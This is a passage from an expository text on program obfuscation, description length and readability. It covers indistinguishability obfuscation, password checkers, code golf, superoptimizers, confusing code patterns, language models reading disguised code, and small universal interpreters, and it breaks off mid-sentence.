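For some restricted kinds of circuit, a canonical form can be found quickly, so the obfuscator is both perfect and efficient. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved this for ordered decision diagrams. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation Are NP-Hard* (Nevin, 2026) describes the same situation for Clifford circuits, a limited class of quantum circuits.

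### Long programs with short descriptions

In practice, obfuscation makes programs longer, so a length limit might seem to be a good defence against it. When Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography in 1976, they suggested making a program confusing by adding "unneeded variables and statements", and commercial tools do much the same. The definition of obfuscation also allows any polynomial growth in length.

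Whether it is depends on which length the budget limits. Let O be a program for an obfuscator, C the original circuit, and r the random bits used in one run. A program that prints the obfuscated circuit O(C; r) needs only to contain these three things and an instruction to run O on C with r. So

K(O(C; r)) ≤ |C| + |r| + |O| + a small term

where the bars stand for length in bits. The small term covers the instruction and some markers to show where each piece ends, and it grows only logarithmically with the lengths.

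Suppose that the circuit takes 10,000 bits to write down, the random bits come from a seed of 256 bits, and the obfuscator is a program of a million bits. If the obfuscated file is a billion bits long, its Kolmogorov complexity is still not much more than 1,010,000 bits, about a thousandth of its length. A budget of two million bits on Kolmogorov complexity would let the file through. (If the obfuscator used fresh coin flips in place of a seed, r might be nearly as long as the file, and the bound would then say very little.)

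A short description of the file can still be readable. The one used in the proof contains C in its original form, so a reader who had it could ignore the obfuscated file and study C. But the budget requires only that a short description exists. The reader may receive just the billion bits, and no general method can recover the shortest description from them.

A limit on the literal size of the circuit is stricter. It excludes the billion-bit file and any disguise that depends on adding material. If the limit is exactly the size of the smallest equivalent circuit, only the smallest circuits meet it. Authors with completely different designs then have to submit the same circuit, apart from ties, just as if they had used the perfect obfuscator. A literal limit therefore does not preserve the author's organisation, and it still allows any short program that computes something hard to predict.

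### The password checker

A password checker is the standard example of such a program. It needs to recognise the right password without containing it, in case somebody steals the file. The usual solution is a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed number of scrambled bits that are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. In Python, with the hash function SHA-256 from the standard library, the check is

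`sha256(x).digest()==h`

where h is the stored hash of the right password. The line has 21 characters and h has 32 bytes, so the program takes 424 bits, apart from the library.

Anyone who knows a little Python can say what each step does and what the program is for, but not which input it accepts. If the password is 16 random bytes, trying all 2^128 possibilities at a trillion a second would take about 10^19 years. If it is "letmein", trying a list of common passwords would reveal it almost at once.

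A point function outputs 1 for exactly one input and 0 for all others, as an ideal password checker does. In *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, Wee (2005) constructed an obfuscator for point functions that meets a slightly relaxed version of the virtual black box definition. An attacker who sees the obfuscated checker can do little better than try likely passwords one after another (a dictionary attack).

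The proof relies on the very strong assumption that there is a scrambling function no efficient method can reverse much better than by guessing. An ordinary one-way function is only hard to reverse as a whole, so it might still reveal the first bit of the password. Wee showed that some assumption of this strength is unavoidable. If circuit satisfiability could be solved noticeably faster than by exhaustive search, no obfuscator for point functions could exist, because an attacker could use the faster method to search for the accepted input. The guarantee also covers only attackers who try to answer a yes-or-no question about the password.

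A reader may not even be able to tell whether there is a password. If h consists of 32 random bytes, almost certainly no 16-byte input has that hash, and the program rejects everything while looking exactly like a working checker. *From Worst-Case Hardness of NP to Quantum Cryptography via Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2025) proves a related result that, under suitable assumptions, no efficient attacker can tell an obfuscated program that accepts one random input from an obfuscated program that accepts none.

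Making the password checker as small as possible would reveal the password. The smallest circuit that accepts a single 128-bit input needs only 127 two-input gates and at most one NOT gate. It can check that the right inputs are 1 and the rest are 0, so its wiring shows the password. The plain test `x==p`, with the 16-byte password p written out, is also shorter than the version with the hash. The password therefore stays hidden only if the program is allowed to be longer than the shortest version. A few dozen extra bytes are enough, and a reader cannot remove them without finding the password first.

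A small change to the program prevents this kind of shortening. Suppose it accepts a 16-byte input if the hash begins with 100 zero bits. If the hash behaves like a random function, about 2^28 (268 million) inputs qualify. A program that listed them would be more than four gigabytes long, so the program that computes the hash is a much shorter description. Yet finding one accepted input would take about 2^100 attempts, or 40 billion years at a trillion attempts per second. Nobody knows whether an even smaller circuit for this function would make the search easier.

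### Limits on what a program can hide

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can turn every program into a virtual black box. Their proof uses the fact that someone who has a program, however scrambled, can give it to another program as input.

Let α and β be random 128-bit secrets. Program C outputs β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise. Program D takes a program as input, runs it on α for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only run C and D on chosen inputs will almost certainly see only zeros, because getting any other output would require guessing one of the secrets. They therefore can't distinguish C from a program that always outputs zeros. But someone who has the code of both programs can run D on C and get a 1, even without understanding either program.

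Barak and colleagues combined the programs C and D into one, with a switch to select between them. Boolean circuits were harder to handle because an obfuscated C might be too large for D's fixed number of inputs. They solved this with a version of D that helps run C one gate at a time on encrypted bits.

Their strongest result is that, if one-way functions exist, there is a family of circuits that can be quickly and exactly reconstructed from *any* equivalent circuit. Someone who can only run the original circuit cannot even work out one particular bit of it. No rewriting hides the source of these circuits, including replacing them with their smallest equivalents. The circuits are contrived, but they rule out a virtual black-box obfuscator that works for every circuit. They do not rule out indistinguishability obfuscation, which allows leaks that every equivalent circuit shares.

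These circuits also bear on Rice's theorem. Barak and colleagues asked whether something similar holds for Boolean circuits, with "no general method" replaced by "no fast method". A literal translation fails because anyone can quickly decide whether a circuit outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0 by running it. They therefore conjectured a scaled-down version of the theorem, in which if a fast method can decide some property of a circuit's function from the circuit, then a fast method can also decide it knowing only the circuit's size and its outputs on chosen inputs.

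Like Rice's theorem, the conjecture applies only to methods that must work in every case, so a person may still understand a particular circuit, such as one for the Luhn check, by reasoning about its gates.

Barak and colleagues showed that a broader version, in which the method has to be right only for circuits of a certain kind, is false if one-way functions exist. Their counterexample is the unobfuscatable family, in which a secret bit of the original circuit is easy to compute from any equivalent circuit but not from the outputs. They left the original conjecture open. Proving it would also prove that P and NP are different. If P and NP were equal, a fast method could decide from a circuit whether it ever outputs 1. No fast method could decide this just by running the circuit, because it would almost never distinguish a circuit that accepts a single random input from one that accepts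 nothing.

### Efficient obfuscators and the cost of finding small circuits

For years nobody knew whether an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator could exist. Researchers proposed many candidates from 2013 onwards, but each relied on a new assumption made for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of the candidates. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave a construction based on four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. The first two are that large systems of linear equations are hard to solve when the results contain errors, which are small but frequent in one case and rare but possibly large in the other. The third concerns bilinear maps on certain algebraic groups. The fourth is that a generator can stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, even though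 each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

The construction is efficient in the theoretical sense that its running time grows polynomially. Its security depends on attackers not having quantum computers. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) explains that a quantum attack breaks the assumption about bilinear maps, and that nobody knows a quantum-resistant version based on equally well-founded assumptions. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) mentions several candidates for a quantum-resistant version, including a recent one that combines an established assumption with a newly invented problem about noisy equations.

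Efficient obfuscation doesn't require finding the smallest circuit, but the two problems are closely connected. In *Synergy Between Circuit Obfuscation and Circuit Minimization*, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Volkovich (2023) studied the minimum circuit size problem. Given a complete table of a function's outputs and a number s, the problem is to decide whether any circuit with at most s gates computes the function. Nobody has proved that this is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. But they showed that if an efficient and secure indistinguishability obfuscator exists, then a fast randomised method for minimum circuit size exists exactly when one exists for every problem in NP. They had already proved a version of this equivalence in *The Power of Natural Properties as Oracles*.

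One direction is easy, because minimum circuit size is a problem in NP. For the other, suppose that a fast method for computing minimum circuit size exists. Such a method would defeat the usual one-way functions of cryptography. Impagliazzo and colleagues used it to build a universal distinguisher, a fast program that can tell apart almost any two random sources of data that differ substantially. The test for whether a formula φ is satisfiable obfuscates φ and an unsatisfiable formula ψ of the same size many times, with fresh random bits each time, and checks whether the distinguisher can tell the results apart. If φ is unsatisfiable, the two formulas compute the same function, so the obfuscator's security guarantees that no fast program can tell the results apart. If φ is satisfiable, the results compute different functions, so they never coincide and the distinguisher separates them.

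If secure obfuscators exist and NP contains problems that are hard for randomised methods, no fast method can reliably determine the size of a function's smallest circuit, even from a complete table of its outputs.

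## Code golf and machine-optimised code

Finding the shortest version of a program is hard in general, but many programmers attempt it by hand as a hobby. In code golf, players compete to write the shortest source code, measured in bytes or characters, that passes a given set of tests. Readability doesn't count, so golfed programs show what people write when only length matters.

### A golfed program and a plain one

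The following Python program prints the prime numbers below 100:

```
for candidate in range(2, 100):
    has_divisor = False
    for divisor in range(2, candidate):
        if candidate % divisor == 0:
            has_divisor = True
    if not has_divisor:
        print(candidate)
```

It has 212 characters. It tries every smaller number from 2 upwards as a divisor, so anyone who knows what a prime is can see why it works. A trick that many golfers know does the same job in 45 characters:

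```
k=P=1
while k<98:P%k and print(k);P*=k*k;k+=1
```

Each step is still easy to follow. If P leaves a remainder when divided by k, the program prints k. It then multiplies P by k squared and goes on to the next k. But no step seems to check k for divisors.

The program works because of Wilson's theorem. When it tests k, P is the square of (k − 1)!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to k − 1. If k is prime, then by the theorem (k − 1)! leaves a remainder of k − 1 when divided by k, so P leaves a remainder of 1. For k = 5, (k − 1)! is 24, and P is 24² = 576 = 5 × 115 + 1. If k is above 4 and not prime, k divides (k − 1)! exactly, so P leaves a remainder of 0.

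The exception is k = 4. The product is then 6, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, but its square, 36, is a multiple of 4. Without the two characters `*k`, which do the squaring, the program would wrongly print 4 but otherwise be right. Even a reader who recognised Wilson's theorem might not see why those characters are there.

Golfers save characters in several other ways here. The variable k is both the number under test and the next factor of P. The limit is 98 because 100 would take one more character, and this works only because neither 98 nor 99 is prime. `and` replaces an `if`, since Python evaluates the right-hand side only when the left-hand side isn't zero. Python also allows whole numbers of any size, which the program needs because P has 300 digits by the time k reaches 97. Replacing the test with `P%k>0==print(k)` would save one more character. Python works through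 this chain of comparisons from the left and stops at the first false one, so it prints k only when `P%k` is above zero. A reader could easily mistake the expression for a mere comparison between zero and an instruction to print.

Names are an obvious thing to shorten, since they take up 83 of the plain version's 212 characters. Golfers also leave out any check that the tests don't require. The one-line Luhn check for card numbers, for example, accepts an empty list of digits because its total is zero.

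### Why a shortest program contains no redundancy

A simple theorem describes what is left at the end of this process. Let p be a shortest program that prints x, and let q be any program that prints p. Someone could then write a program that runs q to get p, and runs p to get x. Its length is the length of q plus a constant c, for the instruction to run the result. It can't be shorter than p, because p is a shortest program for x. So q has at least |p| − c bits, and since this holds for every such q,

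K(p) ≥ |p| − c

The same argument works for programs that take input. *Randomness and Mathematical Proof* (Chaitin, 1975) defines a series of digits as random if the shortest program that produces it has about as many bits as the series. By this definition, if the shortest program for a task is long, the program is itself a random string.

For golfers, the constant is the length of the code needed to unpack a compressed program and run it, which is about sixty characters in Python. If compressing a golfed program saves more than that, the compressed version is shorter even with the unpacking code included.

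A text is redundant if a reader could predict part of it from the rest, and a shortest program has almost no redundancy of any kind. Readers rely on redundancy a great deal. In the plain program, `candidate` appears four times, so a misprint in one of them would stand out. In the golfed program, the loss of `*k` leaves a perfectly valid program that treats 4 as a prime. The Luhn check itself depends on redundancy, because the other digits determine the last digit of a card number, and this is how the check catches errors. Names, repetition and checks do something similar for readers of code. (Other kinds of redundancy, such as the useless statements that software companies add to disguise their programs, only get in the way.)

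Chaitin called a program elegant if no smaller program has the same output. In *Elegant Lisp Programs* he used another version of Berry's paradox to show that nobody can prove a particular large program elegant. For very small programs, though, a computer can try every shorter program.

### Massalin's superoptimizer

*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that searches for the shortest sequence of machine instructions, the elementary operations a processor carries out, that computes a given function. It tries every sequence of one instruction from a chosen set, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one computes the function. The sequences contain no loops, so they always finish.

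Comparing each candidate exactly with the original function was too slow, at about 40 candidates per second, so Massalin first tried each candidate on a few inputs. For the sign function, which gives 1 for positive numbers, 0 for zero and −1 for negative numbers, the first three inputs were −1000, 0 and 456. These eliminated most wrong candidates immediately, and the rest had to give the right answer for every integer from −1024 to 1024. This raised the speed to 50,000 candidates per second. The search also skipped any candidate containing a sequence of instructions that a shorter one could replace. Massalin checked the surviving programs by hand and had yet to find a wrong one. Searching for programs of twelve instructions took several hours.

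A standard compiler needed nine instructions for the sign function on the Motorola 68020 processor. According to Massalin, most programmers would need eight, and clever ones could manage with six. The search found four:

```
add.l   d0,d0
subx.l  d1,d1
negx.l  d0
addx.l  d1,d1
```

The input x starts in register d0, and the answer ends up in d1. Each instruction also sets the carry, a single bit that records an overflow in an addition or a borrow in a subtraction. The first instruction doubles d0, which pushes its top bit, the sign, into the carry. The second subtracts both d1 and the carry from d1, so the old value of d1 doesn't matter. The third replaces d0 with 0 − d0 − carry, and the fourth doubles d1 and adds the carry. The table shows the register that changes and the new carry, for three inputs:

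| Instruction | x = 5 | x = 0 | x = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add.l d0,d0` | d0 = 10, carry 0 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 |
| `subx.l d1,d1` | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = −1, carry 1 |
| `negx.l d0` | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 9, carry 1 |
| `addx.l d1,d1` | d1 = 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | d1 = 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | d1 = −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 |

The third instruction negates d0 only to set the carry whenever x isn't zero, and nothing uses the negated value. This account is incomplete for the lowest possible input, −2,147,483,648. Doubling that number leaves d0 at zero, because its only nonzero bit has moved into the carry. The answer is still −1, because the second instruction leaves a carry of 1 for the third to subtract. Massalin's explanation and the test inputs both omit this case.

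The same processor's sequence for the absolute value also looks baffling at first. After copying x, it uses the pair `add.l d1,d1` and `subx.l d1,d1`, which turns a number into −1 if it is negative and 0 otherwise. Someone who has seen this pair in the sign function can read it as a single step. Massalin noticed several such recurring sequences and hoped to list them. On the Intel 8086, the sign function takes three instructions because one instruction replaces that pair.

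Massalin found the superoptimizer most useful for small pieces of a program whose overall organisation was left as the author wrote it. Granlund and Kenner brought the technique into the widely used GNU C Compiler (*Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, 1992). Hardly anyone needs to read the resulting instruction sequences, as long as the source code still shows what they compute, such as the sign of x.

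### Atoms of confusion

Some short pieces of code mislead people even when they look harmless. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, looked for the smallest patterns that do this, which they called atoms of confusion. They collected 19 candidates from winners of the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, where people compete to write the most baffling program. A short winner from 1984 is a good example:

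```
int i;main(){for(;i["]<i;++i){--i;}"];read('-'-'-',i+++"hello, world!\n",'/'/'/'));}read(j,i,p){write(j/p+p,i---j,i/i);}
```

The program prints "hello, world!". The expression `'-'-'-'` subtracts a character from itself and gives 0, and `'/'/'/'` divides one by itself and gives 1. The program uses the string `]<i;++i){--i;}` only for its length, though it looks like code. It has fourteen characters, as many as the greeting with its line break, so the loop runs fourteen times and prints one character each time. The letter `i` is a counter in the first function and a position in the greeting in the second.

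To test each pattern, Gopstein and colleagues wrote pairs of tiny programs with the same output, one with the pattern and one without. They asked 73 people to work out by hand what the programs print. According to the project's notes, *Existence Experiment*, most participants were students, all had at least three months' experience of C or C++, and each answered 84 of the 126 questions. The variables had names like V1 and V2 in both versions, so the results don't depend on good names.

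Fifteen of the 19 patterns caused significantly more errors. The worst was writing a number in another base. In C, a leading zero means base eight, so `013` is eleven. The share of correct answers was 60 percentage points lower for `013` than for `11`, which is one character shorter. The smallest confirmed gap was 10 points, for `if (4 % 2)` in place of `if ((4 % 2) != 0)`. The golfed prime program uses this shortcut too, and its `and` resembles another confirmed pattern, `V1 && F2()`, which had a fairly large effect. But using multiplication as a logical test made no significant difference, so golfers' tricks are not all equally confusing.

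In a second experiment, 43 people worked through four contest-winning programs with neutral names and tidy formatting. Those who saw versions without the confusing patterns were five times as likely to get the whole output right and gave up one-quarter as often.

Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, found that 7 of 14 code patterns made mistakes between 2.7 and 56 times more likely. Professional code also contains such patterns. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects: Atoms of Confusion in the Wild* (2018) found that fifteen of them together appear about once every 23 lines in 14 popular C and C++ projects.

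These error rates mostly concern the first reading question, what a step does. *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* (Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues, 2020), a study that included two of the original researchers, concluded that correct answers may not be enough to measure understanding. For instance, a person can work out that the golfed program prints 2, 3 and 5 without understanding why.

### How language models read disguised code

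Language models have trouble with disguised code too. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave small open models 20 functions of fewer than fifteen lines and asked for the exact output. Fifty students had already done the same task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the students and for the best of these models, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network):

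| Version of the code | Students | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5 | 63.8 |
| Meaningless names | 38.7 | 64.2 |
| Misleading names | 38.0 | 51.8 |
| Scrambled order of execution | 34.2 | 57.0 |
| Meaningless names and scrambled order | 31.1 | 56.2 |

For functions this short, removing the names hardly mattered, but false names hurt the model's performance considerably. *When Names Disappear* (2025) covers larger models, including GPT-4o, and reports bigger losses when names are removed, often in double digits. Part of the loss may come from memory, because the names apparently helped the models recall well-known test programs. When the researchers changed the inputs of these programs, models sometimes answered with the old outputs, but they did so much less often once the names were removed. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*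 (2026) also reports lower accuracy after four kinds of obfuscation, on 3,300 Java test cases.

These experiments changed ordinary code rather than golfing it, and the models Le and colleagues tested are much weaker than the best ones of 2026. So the results don't directly measure how well a leading model would read the prime program.

### The smallest network that can add

In 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos started a kind of code golf for neural networks. The aim is to build the smallest transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy. Two AI coding tools made the first entries, with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. By mid-April, the leaderboard listed a network with 10 hand-set parameters and a trained network with 62.

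The score leaves out a lot of the description. The rules count repeated parameters once and don't count fixed codes for digit positions, the architecture, or the number of digits in each parameter. Describing a ten-parameter model therefore takes much more than ten small pieces of information, and much of the information about addition can be in the parts the rules don't count.

Zarechnev (2026) reported in *MicroAdder* that a trained network with only 57 parameters got all 10,010 test sums right. Some of the reductions in size also make the network easier to read. A table that gives each of the ten digits two coordinates would take 20 numbers. This network places the digits along an arc of a circle, about 7.7 degrees apart, so three numbers describe the whole table, and a reader who knows what a circle is can understand it at once.

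The last ten parameters, removed in a different way, had formed a separate matrix in the 67-parameter version. The part of the network that detects carries wrote its results through that matrix. In the final version, it shares a matrix with two other parts, one that prepares digits for the network to combine and one that turns the network's final state into an answer. Changing the matrix for one part therefore affects the other two. Zarechnev also found that the network had reached a qualitatively different solution, so a reader can't simply apply an explanation of the larger version to the smaller one.

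### When shorter code is clearer

Experienced programmers often say that shorter code is clearer. They are usually right about ordinary code, because it contains plenty of waste and removing it leaves less to read. The contest winner from 1984 has 120 characters, but `main(){puts("hello, world!");}` does the same thing in 30 and is much clearer. The laboratory door's smallest circuit was also easier to read than either engineer's design.

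Zarechnev's network suggests where shortening a description stops helping the reader. The circle replaced 20 separate numbers with an idea the reader already has. The shared matrix saved space by making unrelated jobs depend on the same numbers, so the reader has to disentangle those jobs. A plain length budget counts both as savings, so it needs two further conditions.

The first is to measure length in a vocabulary that the reader knows. With the mathematical library SymPy loaded, a Python programmer can list the primes below 100 like this:

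`for prime in primerange(2,100):print(prime)`

This takes 43 characters, two fewer than the golfed version, even though it uses full names. The library's code is much longer, but a reader who trusts the library doesn't need to read that code. In the notation K(x|y), the library is part of y.

As with the code in the Occam bound, someone has to fix the vocabulary in advance, or an author could invent a single word for the entire program. The reader also has to know the words in practice. Golfers have designed languages in which one or two symbols can list all the primes up to a limit, but to most people such a program is just a few strange symbols. (A more refined measure could charge more for words that take longer to interpret.)

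The second condition is that each part has only one job. The carry in Massalin's sign function, the variable k in the prime program and the shared matrix in the adder do not meet this condition. Meeting it makes a program longer, but often not by much. In Zarechnev's network, a separate matrix for the carry results would add ten parameters.

A program can meet both conditions and still be unpredictable, and Antihydra's loop is an example.

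## Small interpreters that run unreadable data

A program can look short and clear because the difficult part is in its data. An interpreter takes another program as data and runs it, so a reader can understand the interpreter thoroughly and still not know what it will compute. Similarly, someone who understands every lever of a player piano can't tell which tune it will play, because the holes in the paper roll determine the tune. The data may also be opaque, meaning that the stored bits determine the behaviour but a reader cannot work out their meaning by inspection.

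### The constant in the invariance theorem

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of machine, but only up to a constant, and that constant is the length of an interpreter. Let U and V be two universal machines. The invariance theorem states that there is a number c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

We can prove this by putting an interpreter for V, which is a program that makes U behave like V, in front of the shortest program for x on V. Running the combination on U prints x. The interpreter is the same for every x, and c is its length, including a marker to show where it ends.

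For long descriptions, c hardly matters. If the interpreter takes 20,000 bits, a description of ten million bits grows by at most 0.2 percent. But Antihydra's table takes only 56 bits, so the same interpreter would be more than 350 times as long as the program. For very small programs, the choice of language can therefore affect the length of the description more than the program itself does.

The theorem also sets no limit on c. Suppose an author wants a million-bit program P to count as short. The author can define a language in which the bit 1 means "run P", and a 0 followed by any ordinary program means "run that program". P now takes one bit, and every other program is one bit longer. The theorem still holds, but an interpreter for this language has to contain P, so c is around a million bits.

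Milovanov built a machine of this kind for a proof. If a program starts with a fixed number of zeros, the machine runs the rest in the ordinary way. If it starts with a 1, the machine applies a special function that gives short programs to strings Milovanov chose. This let him influence which strings count as random, meaning that they have no description shorter than themselves. For some universal machines, a fast program could solve the halting problem if it could look up which strings are random. Milovanov proved that no fast program could do this for his machine.

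The Occam bound requires the language to be fixed before anyone writes the program, so an author cannot tailor the language to the program. The author can still put an interpreter inside the program.

### Tupper's formula

Tupper (2001), in *Reliable Two-Dimensional Graphing Methods for Mathematical Formulae with Two Free Variables*, included this inequality as an example of what graphing software might have to plot:

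½ < ⌊mod(⌊y/17⌋ × 2^(−17⌊x⌋ − mod(⌊y⌋, 17)), 2)⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and mod(a, b) is the remainder when a is divided by b. *The formula that plots (almost) everything* (Singh, 2017) explains how to use the inequality. You divide the plane into unit squares and colour each square for which the inequality is true, then look at a strip 106 squares wide and 17 high that starts at height N on the vertical axis. For the right N, the strip shows a picture of the inequality itself. For other values of N, it shows Euler's identity or any other black-and-white picture that fits in the strip.

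The number N holds the picture. Let N be 17 times a whole number B. In all seventeen rows of the strip, ⌊y/17⌋ is then equal to B, and mod(⌊y⌋, 17) is the row number r, from 0 to 16. The right-hand side becomes

⌊mod(B / 2^(17x + r), 2)⌋

Dividing B by 2^k moves its binary digits k places to the right. Taking the remainder modulo 2 removes everything to the left of the units place, and rounding down removes the fraction. This leaves one binary digit of B, and the inequality is true if that digit is 1. So the squares, counted up each column from the bottom left, are the binary digits of B, counted from the right.

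For example, if B is 13, which is 1101 in binary, then N is 221. The lowest four squares of the first column are coloured, blank, coloured and coloured, and all the other squares are blank.

The strip has 1,802 squares, so a picture takes up to 1,802 bits. Singh gives the value of N for the inequality's picture of itself, and it has 543 decimal digits. The formula is tiny by comparison. In Python, the digit for a square is

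`y//17>>17*x+y%17&1`

which has 18 characters, or 144 bits. A reader can understand this line completely without learning anything about the picture. The number determines the whole picture, but nobody can see it by looking at 543 digits. In this case, running the formula solves the problem, because people are good at reading pictures. It would help much less if the number held a program.

### One parameter for any set of data

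Statisticians often measure the size of a model by counting its adjustable parameters. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, showed how badly this can go wrong with a smooth formula that has one parameter, α, and fits any list of numbers between 0 and 1:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α)

Here x is the position in the list, starting from 0, and τ is a fixed whole number that sets the accuracy.

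The formula stores a list of numbers by writing their binary digits one after another. For example, 5/8, 3/8 and 6/8 are 0.101, 0.011 and 0.110 in binary, and joined together they make 0.101011110. Multiplying this by 2³ moves the point three places, and dropping the whole part leaves 0.011110, or about 0.47, which is within 1/8 of the second value, 3/8. Multiplying by 2⁶ instead gives the third value. With τ bits per value, multiplying by 2^(xτ) brings value number x to the front, counting from 0.

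Dropping the whole part makes the function jump, and Boué wanted a smooth one. He used sin²(2πa), which doesn't change when a whole number is added to a, so the whole part no longer has to be dropped. He replaced each value v with a number a for which sin²(2πa) = v, and joined the binary digits of these numbers into one long number a₀. Setting α = sin²(2πa₀) gives the formula above, since arcsin √α is then 2πa₀.

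This slightly reduces accuracy. The sine can magnify an error by a factor of up to 2π, so each value is right only to within π/2^(τ−1). For τ = 8 that is about 0.025, compared with 0.004 for the simple version.

Boué used the formula to draw animals, to reproduce a recording of a voice saying "Hello world", and to make small colour images out of 3,072 numbers each. The single parameter α gets longer as the data grows, because n values at τ bits each need about nτ bits of α. His worked example has 50 values at 8 bits each, so α takes 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits. At the same precision, 100 values take 800 bits.

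He also fitted 95 daily values of the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, with about 760 bits. The fit was excellent up to the last stored day, and after that the predictions were random. The Occam bound also gives no useful guarantee about new data if it counts the bits of α. A classifier that stores one bit for each of m examples has L = m, so the margin is at least √(ln 2 / 2), or 0.59, however many examples there are. The bound can then guarantee only that the error rate is at most 59 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin.

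Counting parameters is a reasonable way to measure length when they all have the same modest precision. Most networks store 16 or 32 bits per parameter, but Boué's numbers were so much longer that he needed a special software library to handle them. A limit on description length therefore has to count all the bits, including those inside each parameter.

### Universal machines and private instruction sets

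A bit budget that includes the interpreter still leaves plenty of room for unreadable data, because interpreters can be very small. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a suitable description on its tape. Yurii Rogozhin published one in 1996 with four states and six symbols. By the same count as for Antihydra, its 24 table entries take 24 × log₂ 49, or about 135 bits, which is less than a quarter of the length of the one-line Luhn check.

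The instructions on its tape are in an unusual language. Rogozhin's machine runs tag systems, which are lists of rules for rewriting a string of letters. At each step, look up the rule for the first letter, add the letters it gives to the end of the string, and delete the first two letters. Here are three rules that Liesbeth De Mol published in 2008:

- a → bc
- b → a
- c → aaa

Starting from three a's, the string changes like this:

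aaa, abc, cbc, caaa, aaaaa

There are now five a's. If you carry on, the next string of only a's has eight, and the ones after that have four, two and one. The rules carry out the Collatz procedure, but they combine tripling, adding one and the halving that always follows into one step. Neither halving nor tripling appears in the rules, so a reader who can apply them perfectly may never notice that they carry out this procedure.

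To run these rules on Rogozhin's machine, an author encodes them as a row of its six symbols. The reader then has to work out that the row encodes a tag system, recover the rules, and recognise the Collatz procedure. John Cocke and Marvin Minsky proved in 1964 that tag systems of this kind can imitate every Turing machine, so an author can translate any program in the same way.

The translation usually makes the program much longer, so a tight length limit would exclude many programs disguised this way. A private instruction set can add far less length. If it has 16 instructions, each needs a four-bit code, and a program of 100 instructions takes 400 bits. The author can assign the codes in 16! (about 21 trillion) different ways, none of which makes the program longer. Specifying the interpreter's assignment takes at most 45 bits.

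Someone who has the interpreter can easily decode a scrambled list of codes by looking up each one and writing out the program in a familiar notation. This no longer works if the meaning of a code changes while the program runs. Ben Olmstead released the programming language Malbolge in 1998 to make programming as difficult as possible. What an instruction does depends on where it is in memory, and the interpreter alters each instruction after running it. The interpreter is a short public C program that a competent programmer can read. But the first working Malbolge program, which printed a greeting, appeared two years after the language's release and was found by a search program.

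Malbolge is an extreme case, but commercial tools for protecting software use a milder form of the same method. They translate part of a program into a new instruction set and include an interpreter for it. Anyone who wants to understand the program has to study the interpreter first.

### Neural networks as interpreters

A neural network can be an interpreter too. In 2023 Angeliki Giannou and colleagues worked out weights for a 13-layer transformer that acts as a small general-purpose computer when its output goes back in as input. The input contains the instructions and the memory they work on, while the weights stay the same for every program. A complete explanation of those weights would explain the instruction set but not what the network does with any particular input.

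Giannou and colleagues chose those weights by hand, but ordinary training can also produce a network capable of this. Dale Schuurmans and colleagues showed in 2024 that one fixed prompt was enough to make Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly apply 2,027 rewriting rules, which together can imitate a universal Turing machine. They did not change the model's weights. (To compute without limit, the model also needs a way to keep adding to its text and reading further along it.)

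People normally give language models tasks in plain language, and the instructions can be very short. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how short in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They defined the complexity of a task T at performance δ as the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on it. The conditional version, C(T_δ | θ), lets the program use a trained model with weights θ without counting the model toward the program's length. It resembles K(x|y), with the model in place of y, but the program has to do well on a range of inputs and doesn't have to be perfect.

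Nobody can compute this length in general, so they looked for the best short programs they could find. They used three open models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Olmo3 with 7 and 32 billion. The tasks were school mathematics problems, translation from English to French, and following instructions such as "use only lowercase". Their programs adapted the models in three ways:

- A prompt gives the model a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task.
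- A set of training examples lets the program train the model further before using it.
- An adapter adds a relatively small number of new weights to the model.

They measured the compressed size of prompts and training examples, using the model itself as part of the compression method. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a piece with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. A piece with probability ½ takes one bit, and a piece with probability 1/1000 takes about ten. The program needs the same model to turn the bits back into text.

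Before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the larger Olmo3 model to 72.2 percent. With about 150 kilobytes, the size of one ImageNet photograph, it reached 78.4 percent. For translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3 model from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard score for how closely a translation matches a human one. The best results for following instructions took a little over 1.25 megabytes. Prompts generally worked best at the shortest lengths, training examples at middle lengths and adapters at the longest.

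The programs are so short because the models do nearly all the work. At 16 bits per parameter, the larger Olmo3 model takes 512 billion bits, more than 100 million times as many as the 4,358-bit program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues state what happens if the model is no longer free:

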